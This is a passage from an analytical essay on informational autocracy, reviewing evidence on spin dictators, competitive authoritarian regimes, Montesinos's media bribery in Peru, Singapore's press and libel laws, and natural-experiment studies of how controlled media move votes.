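Even a real fall in violence would not prove that manipulation replaced it, so Guriev and Treisman also look for evidence of manipulation, mainly in elections. Between the early 1990s and 2012, the share of elections in nondemocracies that drew allegations of media bias towards the incumbent rose from 35 to 58 percent. Among elections in which the state let an opposition run, the share with allegations that it harassed opposition candidates rose from 29 to 45 percent. But international observers attended 26 percent of such elections in the late 1980s and 84 percent by the end of the period, so part of the rise in allegations may be due to better monitoring. Harassing candidates is also a form of coercion, though a milder one than killing them.

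The spread of parliaments is easier to verify. Almost half of nondemocracies had no elected legislature in 1975, but by 2015 more than two thirds had one in which parties outside the government held at least a few seats. The share of nondemocracies with an official ideology fell from 42 percent in 1983 to about 20 percent in the 1990s and 2000s. Dictators were clearly copying more of the forms of democracy, but these figures do not show how many citizens believed in those forms.

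### What dictators talk about

A ruler who depends on a reputation for competence can be expected to talk about results, and one who depends on fear to talk about enemies and punishment. Guriev and Treisman compared speeches to the general public by eighteen leaders. Seven were overt dictators, from Hitler and Stalin to Kim Jong Un, and six were democrats, from Franklin Roosevelt to Barack Obama. The other five were informational autocrats: Putin, Chávez, Nazarbayev, Rafael Correa of Ecuador and, for his later years only, Lee Kuan Yew. A program counted words from three lists, and the table shows the average share of all words that came from each list.

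| Leaders | Violence | Economic performance | Public services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overt dictators | 1.41% | 0.99% | 0.12% |
| Informational autocrats | 0.51% | 2.28% | 0.58% |
| Democrats | 0.65% | 1.87% | 0.32% |

The informational autocrats differ from the overt dictators on all three measures by more than chance would easily explain. Stalin's addresses used about as much violent vocabulary as the prosecutors' closing argument in the war crimes trial of Radovan Karadžić, whereas Lee's sounded almost like an International Monetary Fund briefing.

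Guriev and Treisman drew their word lists from the speeches of overt dictators and democrats, so the lists were likely to separate those two groups. They took no words from the informational autocrats, so that group's position is a fairer test. But they chose the five informational autocrats for their importance and the availability of their speeches. Those speeches all date from 1980 or later, while several of the overt dictators are from the 1930s and 1940s, so some of the contrast may reflect the period. With only five informational autocrats and six democrats, the test could also miss a sizeable difference between those groups. An able and honest leader would talk about growth and hospitals too, so the word counts cannot show whether the speakers were deceiving anyone.

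### Who notices censorship

The theory also requires the informed elite to see things that the public does not. Guriev and Treisman tested this with about a million answers, from 2006 to 2017, to a Gallup World Poll question about whether the media in the respondent's country had a lot of freedom. They used a university degree as a proxy for elite membership and compared people in the same country and year, so that differences between countries could not produce the result. Where the press was free, graduates and everyone else gave the same answers. As press freedom fell, a gap opened, and in the most censored countries graduates were almost eight percentage points less likely than others to call the media free.

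The gap is in the direction the theory predicts, but it is small. In a heavily censored country, the share of people who say the media are free would be only about eight percentage points higher among non-graduates than among graduates. Either much of the public also notices the censorship, or many graduates miss it.

Education is also a rough measure of how informed people are. A graduate in a government job may know less about censorship, or have more reason to deny it, than a printer who never finished school. The gap would shrink if graduates were co-opted or afraid to answer honestly, and it would widen if less educated people were afraid, even if they knew just as much.

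Guriev and Treisman checked whether graduates were simply more discontented. They found that graduates in nondemocracies were more satisfied with their lives than other people but approved less of their leaders. The lower approval remained after controlling for income. However, the same pattern appeared in flawed democracies (those with Polity scores of 6 to 8), so it is not unique to dictatorships. The data also can't be used to compare spin and fear dictatorships, because Gallup rarely worked in the harshest ones and had no surveys from North Korea or Syria and only one from Cuba. The gap in knowledge between educated people and their neighbours might be just as large under a fear dictatorship.

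### Disputed labels and causes

In the Democracy Paradox interview *Sergei Guriev Revisits Spin Dictators* (2023), Guriev said that spin dictators have fewer political killings and political prisoners. This is true by definition, since a leader who exceeds the limit on either is not classified as one. The fall in violence from one decade's leaders to the next is better evidence, because it covers all long-serving dictators, whatever their type.

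Several reviewers of *Spin Dictators* accept that trend but question the two categories. Alderman asks whether political science needed another division into two types that real regimes do not fit. She points to Lee Morgenbesser, who two years earlier used 73 indicators to sort authoritarian regimes into "retrograde" and "sophisticated" ones. She also doubts the accuracy of data on political prisoners and public attitudes, but is convinced by the overall argument for a shift towards spin. Khalilzada thinks the book neglects earlier research on how authoritarian regimes adapt. Bronnikov (2023), writing after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, thinks the book leaves open the problem of leaders who return from manipulation to fear. Begović (2023), like Treisman, counts Putin among these leaders. The dataset stops in 2015, so it misses such late reversals.

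Hungary, the best-known European example of an informational autocracy, adds little or nothing to the figures on killings and prisoners. Guriev and Treisman gave Orbán's government that label in 2019, and Levitsky and Way (2020), in *The New Competitive Authoritarianism*, called it the clearest case of a new kind of competitive authoritarianism. But by Levitsky and Way's account Hungary was a stable democracy until 2010, so by 2015 Orbán had barely had time to complete the five undemocratic years that the dataset requires.

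Reviewers disagree most with the book's explanation of the trend. Guriev and Treisman attribute it to a "modernization cocktail" of post-industrial economies, globalisation and a liberal international order. Begović calls this more or less informed guesswork, because the book does not say when these forces will produce democracy, spin or no change. He notes that the Soviet Union had very many university graduates and was still a fear dictatorship. His complaint that Guriev and Treisman offer no theory is unfair to their academic papers, which set out a formal one. But the evidence for that theory is mostly correlation. Education rose in many nondemocracies while violence fell, but the number of Marxist governments also fell and the Cold War ended in the same years.

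Begović also asks why popular rulers cheat in elections they would win anyway. Guriev and Treisman answer that a larger margin can give a ruler enough seats to change the constitution, and can strengthen his legitimacy even if people suspect some fraud. Begović finds neither reason persuasive. The question matters for the whole thesis because a popular ruler who cheats may doubt that his popularity will last, or may want to impress opponents he has not persuaded.

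### How competitive authoritarian regimes ended

Levitsky and Way followed regimes instead of individual leaders, which avoids the five-year minimum. In *Competitive Authoritarianism*, they identified 35 countries that had a competitive authoritarian regime at some point between 1990 and 1995, fourteen of them in Africa, and found that most had not become stable democracies by 2010. Their 2020 article extends the record to 2019. By then, fifteen had democratised, among them Mexico, Taiwan, Peru and Croatia. Six, including Serbia and Nicaragua, had democratised and then slipped back. Belarus, Cambodia, Cameroon and Russia had become fully authoritarian. The other ten, such as Tanzania and Zimbabwe, had stayed competitive authoritarian.

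Of the 35 regimes, 21 became democracies at least for a time, so unfair competition was more often temporary than permanent. The total hardly changed because new cases replaced the old ones, and Levitsky and Way counted 32 such regimes in 2019.

These outcomes are weaker evidence of how long individual rulers last. In Zambia and Madagascar, two of the unbroken ten, governments fell and new authoritarians took over. Voters or protesters in such countries could remove a ruler without making it any easier to remove the next one.

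Levitsky and Way explain the outcomes without much reference to what citizens believed. In their 2010 account, countries with close ties to the West democratised. Elsewhere, regimes with a strong party and state survived, while those without them were unstable. Western pressure later weakened, and by 2019 competitive authoritarianism had returned to Central America and eastern Europe, where it had almost disappeared by 2004.

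Their account offers another reason for low levels of violence, which is that some rulers are too weak to crush opposition. Two thirds of the regimes on the 2019 list were in sub-Saharan Africa, the region with the weakest states. In Kyrgyzstan in 2010, a few thousand lightly armed protesters overwhelmed the police and drove out the president. A ruler this weak could meet Guriev and Treisman's limits on killings and prisoners without being good at persuasion.

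Levitsky and Way put Hungary, Turkey, the Philippines and Venezuela in a separate group. Institutions in these countries were stronger, so would-be autocrats first had to win large majorities, through populist or nationalist appeals, before they could rewrite the rules. These cases are much closer to the spin model. Even in these cases, it was hard to judge from outside how secure a ruler was. Levitsky and Way wrote in January 2020 that Orbán's hold on power appeared secure, and six years later he lost an election.

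### Autocracies since 2015

The most recent worldwide count is from V-Dem, a research project that combines the judgements of thousands of country experts. Its *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. Of the autocracies, 57 are electoral, meaning they hold multiparty elections for the executive, but the elections aren't free or fair enough for the countries to count as democracies. The other 35 are closed, meaning they hold no multiparty elections for the executive. Electoral autocracy is the most common type of government in the world, and 46 percent of the world's people live under it.

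V-Dem's count of electoral autocracies is not a count of spin dictatorships. It includes Russia, Cambodia and Nicaragua, which Levitsky and Way regard as fully authoritarian, as well as Singapore and Hungary. Nord and colleagues estimate that, allowing for measurement error, there could be anywhere from 84 to 105 autocracies in total.

Some recent changes do not fit a steady move from fear to spin. The number of closed autocracies rose from 22 in 2019 to 35 in 2025, so more rulers now hold no competitive elections. Over the decade to 2025, torture of political opponents grew substantially worse in 33 countries and entered V-Dem's list of the twenty most widespread declines for the first time. Guriev and Treisman's figures end in 2015, when V-Dem's comparison begins, so the newer figures do not overturn them. The count of 33 also leaves out countries that improved, and experts' ratings of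 torture cannot be compared with numbers of deaths. Still, the newer figures make it risky to assume that violence kept falling after 2015.

Over the same decade, media censorship worsened in even more countries (44). Of the 44 governments that are becoming more autocratic, 32 use it, more than use any other tactic. Manipulation and repression have therefore been growing together, which fits models in which they reinforce each other better than models in which one replaces the other.

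### Why counts cannot isolate a technique

A technique's popularity among autocrats does not show that it keeps them in power. Libel suits are an example. According to Levitsky and Way, independent newspapers in Croatia had faced more than 230 government-sponsored libel suits by 1997. They also report that Mahathir's government in Malaysia went through a "suing craze" after the crisis of 1998, and that Cameroon prosecuted more than fifty journalists in the late 1990s. By 2019 Levitsky and Way classed Croatia and Malaysia as democracies and Cameroon as fully authoritarian.

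The suits may still have helped all three governments for a while. Cross-country counts cannot show whether they did, because the same rulers also slanted the media, spent state money on their campaigns and prosecuted their rivals. Nearly all of the 35 regimes had an uneven playing field, so there are almost no similar regimes without one to compare them with. Rulers also choose their techniques partly in response to danger. If the rulers in most danger censor most, censorship will be associated with falls from power even where it delayed them. To measure the effect of a single technique, researchers need more detailed evidence than country-level data, such as a record of the bribes a ruler paid, or a comparison of neighbouring towns where only some could receive an independent television channel.

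## Regime records: how Peru and Singapore bought or deterred criticism

Peru has an unusually full record of what a government paid to silence its critics. Vladimiro Montesinos, who ran the intelligence service under Alberto Fujimori, president from 1990 to 2000, bribed judges, politicians and media owners. He had many of them sign for the money, and he filmed the meetings. Singapore has left no comparable archive. Its government wrote most of its controls on the press into published law, and libel suits made some kinds of criticism very expensive.

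### The price list in Peru

Fujimori had real successes to advertise. Inflation fell from over 7,000 percent in 1990 to 10 percent in 1995, and in 1992 police captured the leader of Shining Path, a Maoist insurgency. In April 1992 he also closed Congress, suspended the constitution and dismissed many judges. Calderón Bentin (2018), in *The Politics of Illusion*, cites polls from the next day in which 71 to 87 percent of Peruvians approved of closing Congress. But according to *The Permanent Coup* (2005), an account of his rule, polls often showed wide disapproval of his policies on the military, human rights and the constitution. He and Montesinos studied surveys closely, quoted the favourable ones and ignored the rest.

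McMillan and Zoido's *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004) covers the regime's last three years, when Montesinos mainly aimed to win Fujimori a third term. It is based on receipts, contracts, testimony and transcripts of 66 taped meetings. The table gives its figures in US dollars.

| Recipients | Typical payment per month | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000 | about $250,000 for all judges |
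| Politicians | $5,000 to $20,000 | under $300,000 |
| The three largest private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | over $3 million for all channels |

A congressman officially earned about $4,500 a month, plus about the same amount for expenses, so a bribe could triple his income. The total for judges is partly a guess, because the receipts account for only about $100,000 and McMillan and Zoido filled in plausible sums for 26 judges whose payments they could not trace.

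The television figure is probably too low. Calderón Bentin puts the payments to the owner of Channel 4 at $22.7 million over 1999 and 2000, compared with the $9 million contract in the earlier study. Owners also received favours that are not counted in the cash totals. Montesinos arranged court rulings and loans for them, and state advertising grew by 52 percent between 1997 and 1999. Hungary's government later used state advertising in a similar way.

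### Why television cost most

Montesinos could choose which politicians to buy. After the 2000 election, Fujimori's party held 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, ten short of a majority. Montesinos had 69 opposition members to approach, so if one asked for too much, he could try another. He paid twelve to change sides and five more to stay in their parties as informants. He could not be selective with television, because a single popular channel that stopped cooperating could tell the whole country what the others were hiding.

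Suppose each accomplice has a 95 percent chance of staying loyal for a year, whatever the others do. A majority that needs ten defectors and has bought twelve can lose two, so it has a 98 percent chance of surviving the year. Montesinos bought six private television outlets. If he needed all six, he would have only a 74 percent chance of keeping them all for a year at the same rate of loyalty.

Each of those owners could in effect veto the scheme, and could ask for a share of what the whole scheme was worth to Montesinos. The tapes show something closer to haggling than to the formal model of informational autocracy, in which the ruler pays each member of the elite just enough to make silence worthwhile. Montesinos told a crony that he had offered one congressman five thousand dollars a month, heard that the man would spend that in a week, and agreed to twenty thousand.

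McMillan and Zoido's other explanation is that television could do more damage. Someone who learns privately that the government is corrupt has little reason to protest alone. A broadcast informs everyone and lets them know that everyone else has heard. McMillan and Zoido write the value of control as V(M, J), where M is 1 if Montesinos controls the media and 0 if he doesn't, and J is the same for the judiciary. They argue that V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, but V(0, 1) = 0, which means that controlling the courts adds value if he also controls the media but has no value otherwise.

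They conclude from the prices that television was the strongest check on the government. The prices don't quite prove that, because an accomplice with a veto can charge more even if he could do no more harm than anyone else. If Fujimori had needed a unanimous Congress, its members would have become expensive too. Television owners were also richer than judges, although most of their channels were deep in debt. The prices are better evidence of who could block the scheme than of which institution protected Peruvians best.

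### Contracts for the evening news

No court would enforce a bribe, so Montesinos had to design deals that both sides had reason to keep. He usually paid in monthly instalments, so a recipient who defected would lose the remaining payments. Channel 2's contract gave him full control of its news for $500,000 a month. In return for each payment, the channel gave him a letter of credit for the same amount, which he would destroy once the channel had done its part. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1 percent a day, rising to 5 percent after a week. The channel had to show him each day's news before broadcast, and it could not mention a candidate or any political issue without his written approval.

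Vladimiro Montesinos, Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief, told associates that he met the television owners every day at 12:30 to plan the evening news. One tabloid had a contract that paid it $3,000 to $4,000 for a front-page headline and $500 for a short item. Montesinos also filmed himself paying bribes, and he could ruin anyone who turned against him by releasing the films. Doing so would ruin him too, so he could release them only if he had already lost everything. The films also made it unsafe for Fujimori to dismiss him.

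The treatment of Baruch Ivcher showed the owners what would happen if they refused. Ivcher, an Israeli-born businessman who became a Peruvian citizen in 1984, owned 54 percent of Channel 2. By his account, the government offered him $19 million in early 1997 for a veto over the channel's news, and he turned it down. The offer equaled 38 monthly payments under the contract his successors later signed. In April the channel reported that military intelligence had tortured one of its own agents, and that Montesinos's income far exceeded his salary.

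In May the government issued a decree that allowed it to cancel the citizenship of naturalised Peruvians. In July it cancelled Ivcher's, on the grounds that his file was missing from the state's archive. Only citizens could own a television channel, so he could no longer legally own his. A judge suspended his rights as a shareholder and put the minority owners in charge. In September they took over and shut out the journalists of the channel's investigative programme.

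When a subordinate later suggested death threats against Ivcher, Montesinos called the idea madness and said that such methods had caused Pinochet's problems. Montesinos did run death squads, but their victims were mostly peasants and students, whose deaths attracted less attention than a television owner's would have. Even the legal action against Ivcher provoked a backlash. Crowds protested in Lima, Peru's bishops and the US House of Representatives condemned the government, and Fujimori withdrew Peru from the jurisdiction of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights after it took up the case. The government could not risk the same reaction over every channel, which helps explain why the remaining owners could charge so much.

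### Judges who could be replaced

Peru's courts stayed open throughout and heard Ivcher's challenge to the loss of his citizenship. They sent it back once over a procedural error and finally rejected it in April 1998. Three of the judges who dealt with his affairs, including the one who suspended his shareholder rights, appear on McMillan and Zoido's list of bribe-takers.

Besides paying bribes, the government had by 1997 moved 73 percent of judges to provisional posts, from which it could dismiss them. Montesinos could often steer sensitive lower-court cases to friendly judges, and in the Supreme Court he needed only three of the five votes. Honest judges remained, but they had few ways to reach the public, and the tabloids could smear anyone who tried.

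The Constitutional Court was more of an obstacle. The 1993 constitution allowed a president one immediate re-election, which Fujimori had used in 1995. In 1996 Congress passed a law under which his first term did not count. The court had seven judges and needed six votes to strike down a law. Three judges ruled that the new law could not apply to Fujimori, and the other four abstained. In May 1997 Congress dismissed the three, leaving too few judges to strike down any law. *The Permanent Coup* takes its title from steps like this, by which a loyal majority in Congress dismantled the constitution piece by piece without military force.

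### The collapse of 2000

The one television channel Montesinos did not buy was Channel N, a cable news service owned by the newspaper *El Comercio*, with a few tens of thousands of subscribers. The owners may have valued their reputation too highly to sell, but Montesinos also thought that such outlets hardly mattered. On one tape he dismisses *El Comercio* because it printed only 80,000 copies, and says he is worried instead about Channel 4, which reached two million people.

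The end began when Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, Montesinos's bookkeeper and one of the few people he trusted, stole a tape of him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. The tape reached two other congressmen, Fernando Olivera and Luis Iberico. Iberico had directed Channel 2's investigative programme until the takeover, and Montesinos had later paid another channel's owner $50,000 to dismiss him and a colleague.

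On 14 September 2000 Olivera showed the tape at a press conference in a Lima hotel. Channel N broadcast it repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people without cable. Montesinos ordered the owners of the other channels to play the story down, warning them that if he fell, they would fall too, but they began to show the tape anyway. Kouri then went on television to say that the money was a personal loan, which probably helped to spread the news.

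On 16 September, six weeks into his third term (*Autoritarismus in Peru*), Fujimori announced that he would give up office and hold new elections. Montesinos fled the country. On 17 November Congress reinstated the three constitutional judges. Two days later, 66 days after the collapse began, Fujimori resigned from a hotel in Tokyo, having left Peru on what he presented as a diplomatic trip.

This happened so fast because each owner's silence was useful only while the others stayed silent. Once much of Lima had seen the tape, a channel that ignored it protected nobody and drew suspicion to itself. In the calculation of how much lying rational citizens accept, a weak independent source does the ruler no harm. Channel N was weak in that sense for most of its existence, until it obtained evidence that larger channels could not ignore.

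The tape was only one cause of the government's fall. Economic growth had averaged only 1.2 percent a year since 1998, and many Peruvians had taken to the streets over a third election that they thought Fujimori had rigged. *The Fall of the Alberto Fujimori Government* argues that the regime's own electoral and institutional rules also contributed. Exposure endangers a ruler like Fujimori but does not always remove him. In the same year, a Ukrainian opposition politician released recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma could be heard ordering officials to harass opponents and manipulate votes. Thousands protested, but Kuchma waited them out and stayed in power.

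Both leaks came from people close to the ruler, a bookkeeper in one case and a bodyguard in the other. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people, and any of them with proof could have leaked it, as Pinchi Pinchi did. A ruler who could replace such helpers with machines would have fewer people to pay and less reason to fear a leak.

### What leaked records can prove

A signed receipt with a matching film proves that a payment took place, who took it and what he promised in return. The archive is also good evidence that Montesinos thought television mattered most, since he spent most of his bribe money and much of his own time on it. It cannot show whether he was right, because only evidence about viewers could establish whether bought coverage won Fujimori many votes or few.

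The archive has gaps even on the payments. Peru's Congress held more than 1,600 tapes when McMillan and Zoido wrote, but had released only a fraction of them, and many Peruvians believed that Fujimori had taken several hundred more. Montesinos also exaggerated. On one tape he boasts of paying every channel $2 million a month, more than any of the contracts show.

A more serious bias is that researchers mostly see the records of schemes that failed. Montesinos's records became public because his scheme collapsed, while schemes that still work remain secret. The failed schemes may have had more accomplices than usual, more paperwork or a more resentful insider, so the Peruvian case could make covert bribery look more fragile than it normally is.

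Singapore raises the opposite problem, which is that people study it because its system lasted. George (2005), in *Calibrated coercion and the maintenance of hegemony in Singapore*, cites the political scientist Larry Diamond's count of seven electoral autocracies in the 1960s and 1970s. Only Singapore and Malaysia remained electoral autocracies into the 2000s. Other governments may have tried similar methods and lost power, so Singapore's success does not show how often the methods succeed.

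### Who appoints Singapore's editors

In its early years, Lee Kuan Yew's government detained more than 100 political prisoners, according to Guriev and Treisman, and it held one alleged communist for over 25 years. In May 1971 it detained four executives of a Chinese-language newspaper, accused an English-language one of taking communist money, and withdrew the licence of another, the *Singapore Herald*. Students and other readers raised money to save the *Herald*, and foreign businessmen worried about a government that interfered so freely with private companies. Lee won, but George argues that the backlash persuaded him to look for a way to win without a fight.

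The result was a new press law, the *Newspaper and Printing Presses Act 1974*, published by Singapore Statutes Online. It left newspapers in private hands but gave the government a say over who runs them. At least 1 percent of a newspaper company's capital must be management shares, which only holders approved by a minister may own. On any vote to appoint or dismiss a director or a member of staff, each management share carries 200 votes and each ordinary share carries one. If one of a company's 100 shares is a management share, its holder therefore has about two thirds of the vote on who edits the paper. The minister can withdraw approval from a holder, who then loses those votes. Nobody may hold 12 percent or more of the company without the minister's consent.

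The government placed the management shares with banks and other established firms, which Lee expected to stay politically neutral and protect stability because their business depended on it. South China Morning Post's *Singapore's press overhaul will stay true to Lee Kuan Yew's 50-year-old blueprint* similarly describes the whole design as working with the owners' profit motive instead of against it. The arrangement avoids the weakness that ruined Montesinos. The shareholders have no secret payment to reveal, and none has a veto, because the minister can lawfully replace any of them.

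Singapore's editors limited much of the remaining criticism themselves. When a retired official took charge of the *Straits Times* group in 1982, Lee told him to treat the flagship paper like a china bowl, since it would be useless to the government if readers stopped believing it. George also quotes an editor who wrote in 1981 that the papers were becoming "a little more confident, assertive, and critical", and remarks that editors were still saying much the same in 2005. Readers complained, but unlike many Malaysians, most did not leave for independent websites. They also tended to blame the newspapers rather than the law. This fits the models in which a government limits bias to keep its audience. There is little direct evidence of self-censorship, though, because editors who drop a story rarely record why.

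The commercial side of the design has since weakened. *Remaking an untenable media system* (George, 2021) describes a press under financial pressure as well as excessive state control. That year, the main newspaper company announced it would move its papers to a non-profit body.

Lee openly defended the system, arguing that press freedom must come second to Singapore's needs and to the purposes of an elected government, and that a rich press baron should not decide what voters read. Singapore had gone through ethnic riots and a communist insurgency, and its leaders thought a small country could not risk more. That history is a reasonable argument for laws against incitement, but a weaker one for letting a minister influence the choice of editors. The appeal to an elected government is also circular, since voters choose that government partly based on what those editors print.

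### Real law at a high price

Singapore's courts have served its rulers differently from Peru's, through the law of libel. Foreign companies trust the judges to settle commercial disputes, and no record like Montesinos's suggests that anyone buys political verdicts. But a critic who accuses a minister of dishonesty has to prove that the accusation is true, and the minister does not have to show that the critic knew it was false. Damages can reach hundreds of thousands of Singapore dollars, and the constitution bars undischarged bankrupts from parliament.

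J. B. Jeyaretnam, who in 1981 became the first opposition politician to win a seat since independence, lost his place in parliament in 2001 after a court declared him bankrupt over unpaid libel damages. Chee Soon Juan, leader of the Singapore Democratic Party, went bankrupt in 2006 after failing to pay S$500,000 to Lee and Lee's successor, Goh Chok Tong. He could not stand in the 2006 and 2011 elections.

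The government answers that honest leaders have to defend their names because people will believe accusations of corruption that ministers let pass, and that a minister who sues must face cross-examination. This is a serious argument in a country where trust in clean government is a large part of the ruling party's appeal. But such a law also deters many people who are right. Suppose a critic has a true accusation and an 80 percent chance of proving it in court. If losing would cost S$500,000, speaking out carries an expected loss of S$100,000, plus any legal fees the critic could not recover after winning.

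Leaders of the People's Action Party have almost always won these suits. Deferential judges or careless critics could explain that record. Ministers also choose when to sue, and if they picked only strong cases, they would often win even before a neutral court.

### Earned and managed popularity

Singapore's government has also governed well by most measures. The country is rich and safe, has little corruption, and provides public housing for most of its people. George treats coercion as one of several reasons for the party's dominance, and accepts that much of the party's support is "genuine and freely-given". He borrows a scale from the political theorist David Held that lists seven reasons why people comply with a government, from having no choice to thinking the arrangement ideal. He writes that most studies find all seven in Singapore. Election results cannot distinguish these reasons,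 because grateful voters and resigned ones cast the same vote.

In the general election of May 2025, the first under Prime Minister Lawrence Wong, the People's Action Party won 65.6 percent of the vote and 87 of the 97 seats. The Workers' Party took the other ten. The gap between votes and seats comes largely from winner-takes-all districts, most of which elect a team of four or five members. The ruling party's share of the vote was 60 percent in 2011, 70 percent in 2015 and 61 percent in 2020. Swings of that size suggest that voters judge the government. The government also responds to them, as when it cut ministers' pay and built more public housing after the poor result of 2011.

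This record fits poorly with the basic formal model, in which only incompetent rulers spend anything on manipulation. Singapore's leaders were competent and still controlled the press for half a century. They may have wanted insurance against bad years or weaker successors, or they may have sincerely believed that a free press would mislead people. Either motive could apply to a ruler with no failures to hide, including a well-meaning steward. Citizens could be right to think well of such a steward and still have trouble noticing if it changed.

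If a ruler's performance declined for a long time while his controls on criticism stayed the same, the effect on his popularity would help to show how much of it he had earned. Peru came close to this test when Fujimori lost support as growth slowed and he pursued a third term, although he had more of television under contract than ever. This suggests his popularity had depended more on results than on the coverage he bought, though anger over the election makes it hard to be sure. Singapore has had recessions since 1965, but none long enough to test its government in the same way.

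## Natural experiments: how far controlled media move votes

A ruler's supporters are more likely to watch his television station, so its viewers may vote for him even if it changed no one's mind. Researchers therefore look for natural experiments, in which something unrelated to politics, such as a line of hills, determined who could receive a broadcast. If two neighbouring towns voted alike until one came within range of a transmitter, a later difference in their votes is probably due to the broadcasts.

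### From votes to a persuasion rate

The difference in votes understates how persuasive the broadcasts were, because many people within range never tuned in and many of those who did already agreed. The persuasion rate corrects for both. It is the share of people not already convinced whom a message changes once it reaches them. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced it in 2007, in a study of Fox News in the United States. The formula is

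f = (Δy ÷ Δe) ÷ (1 − y₀),

where Δy is the difference in votes between places with and without the signal, Δe is the difference in the share of people exposed, and y₀ is the share who would have voted that way without the message.

Suppose that 40 more people in every 100 watch a channel in towns that receive its signal than in towns that don't, and the party it favours does 4 points better there. If 60 percent of people would have voted for the party anyway, that includes 24 of the 40 extra viewers. Four of the other 16 voted for it because of the channel, so the persuasion rate is 0.04 ÷ 0.40 ÷ 0.40 = 25 percent.

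A persuasive channel can change few votes if most people already agree with it. If the party started with 85 percent support, the same channel would add only 1.5 points. The estimated persuasion rate is also only as accurate as the estimate of who watched. DellaVigna and Kaplan calculated that Fox persuaded between 3 and 28 percent of its viewers to vote Republican, depending on how they measured the audience.

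### Russia's one independent channel

During Russia's parliamentary election of December 1999, NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government, and about three quarters of the population could receive it. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) treat whether a place could receive NTV as a matter of chance, after allowing for measurable differences between places. They estimate that access to NTV cut the vote for the government party, Unity, by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote for the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and lowered turnout by 3.8 points. In their survey, NTV's viewers were also more likely to vote for the opposition than other people who had reported the same voting intentions a month earlier.

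NTV's persuasiveness depends on which votes one counts. In a 2010 review of such studies, DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow put the persuasion rate at 7.7 percent for votes that the opposition gained. But NTV was better at dissuading people from voting for Unity, and it could dissuade only those who would otherwise have done so. Unity won about 23 percent nationally. If NTV reduced its vote share by 8.9 points wherever people could receive the channel, Unity would have won about 30 percent without it. That would mean NTV dissuaded roughly three in ten of the would-be Unity voters within range, and a larger share of those who watched.

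NTV could sway votes more easily because Unity was only a few months old and few voters had any lasting attachment to it. NTV was also far from neutral, since its owner, Vladimir Gusinsky, backed some of Unity's rivals. Places with and without the channel may have differed in ways that nobody measured. Still, the result fits the theoretical example in which a critical newspaper harms a ruler only once it reaches enough people. NTV reached three quarters of the country, well past that point, and in 2001 the state-controlled gas company Gazprom took it over.

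Mobile internet later gave people in many more countries a source outside their government's control. In *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (2021), Sergei Guriev, Nikita Melnikov and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya matched Gallup interviews with about 840,000 people in 116 countries, from 2008 to 2017, to maps of mobile broadband coverage. Phone companies might have expanded first into places where opinion was already changing, so the researchers also used the frequency of lightning, which damages equipment and slows the spread of networks.

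On average, approval of the government fell as mobile broadband coverage grew. This happened only where the internet was uncensored, and the drop was larger where the government censored traditional media. Some of this distrust was justified. When real scandals broke, such as the Panama Papers, people in regions with mobile broadband came to see their government as more corrupt. In Europe, though, only anti-establishment populist parties gained from the incumbents' losses, and the rest of the opposition gained nothing. Access to uncensored information made voters harder to please but not necessarily better at choosing a replacement.

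### Who runs the transmitter, and who is listening

Control of German radio changed in 1933 but the transmitters stayed in place, so researchers can separate the effect of radio from the effect of whoever controlled it. Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany*, compared places with and without access to radio. While the Weimar government ran the stations and broadcast news favourable to itself, Nazi support grew more slowly in places with access. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and by the election of 5 March, the last with competing parties, the effect had reversed and radio was winning votes for the Nazis.

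Any fixed difference between places with good and poor reception, such as in wealth or urbanization, cannot easily explain why radio first hurt the Nazis and then, five weeks after they took it over, helped them. How radio helped them is less clear. During the campaign, stormtroopers attacked the Nazis' opponents and police arrested thousands of Communists, so some listeners may have taken the broadcasts as proof that the Nazis were now in charge. Propaganda can work this way, as a signal of strength, even on people it does not persuade.

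Once the dictatorship was established, radio helped the party to recruit members and encouraged ordinary people to denounce Jews to the authorities. The antisemitic broadcasts worked best where antisemitism had a long history, and they backfired where it had historically been weak.

Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018), in *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, found a similar split in Ukraine. Russian analogue television crosses the border, and because of the terrain some Ukrainian settlements receive it clearly while their neighbours get nothing. In 2014 Ukraine held presidential and parliamentary elections shortly after President Viktor Yanukovych abandoned office and Russia annexed Crimea. Peisakhin and Rozenas compared precinct results and survey answers from places with and without the signal. Among people exposed to Russian television, those who had supported pro-Russian candidates moved further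 towards Russia's side, while those who already disliked Russia either did not respond or turned further against it. The surveys also recorded changes in attitudes, so Russian television did more than persuade existing supporters to vote.

The total effect of such a channel therefore depends on who lives within range. Suppose it raises support for pro-Russian parties by 10 points among sympathisers and lowers it by 5 points among everyone else. The parties then gain 5.5 points in a town where 70 percent are sympathisers and lose 2 points in a town where 20 percent are. In both towns, the gap in support between the two groups grows by 15 points. The border region that Peisakhin and Rozenas studied had long favoured pro-Russian candidates, and the channel helped them overall there. The same broadcasts might have hurt those candidates in the west of the country.

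This limits what a ruler can do with a loyal but partisan channel. It can keep his supporters behind him through a bad year, but once most people have turned against him, more of its coverage may lose him votes. The Ukrainian case is an imperfect guide because the channel was foreign and its government was backing an armed conflict in Ukraine, and viewers may be more forgiving of bias in a domestic channel.

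### Venezuela closes its most popular channel

Radio Caracas Televisión (RCTV) was the most watched channel in Hugo Chávez's Venezuela. It mainly broadcast soap operas, game shows and comedy, but its news was hostile to Chávez. Its 20-year licence expired at midnight on 27 May 2007, and the government refused to renew it, accusing the channel of breaking broadcasting laws and taking part in the 2002 coup attempt. A state channel, TVes, took over RCTV's channel number and transmitters overnight. RCTV said that the government had warned it but never penalised it, while stations that had been penalised kept their licences. The Committee to Protect Journalists, in *Static in Venezuela*, judged the process arbitrary and opaque.

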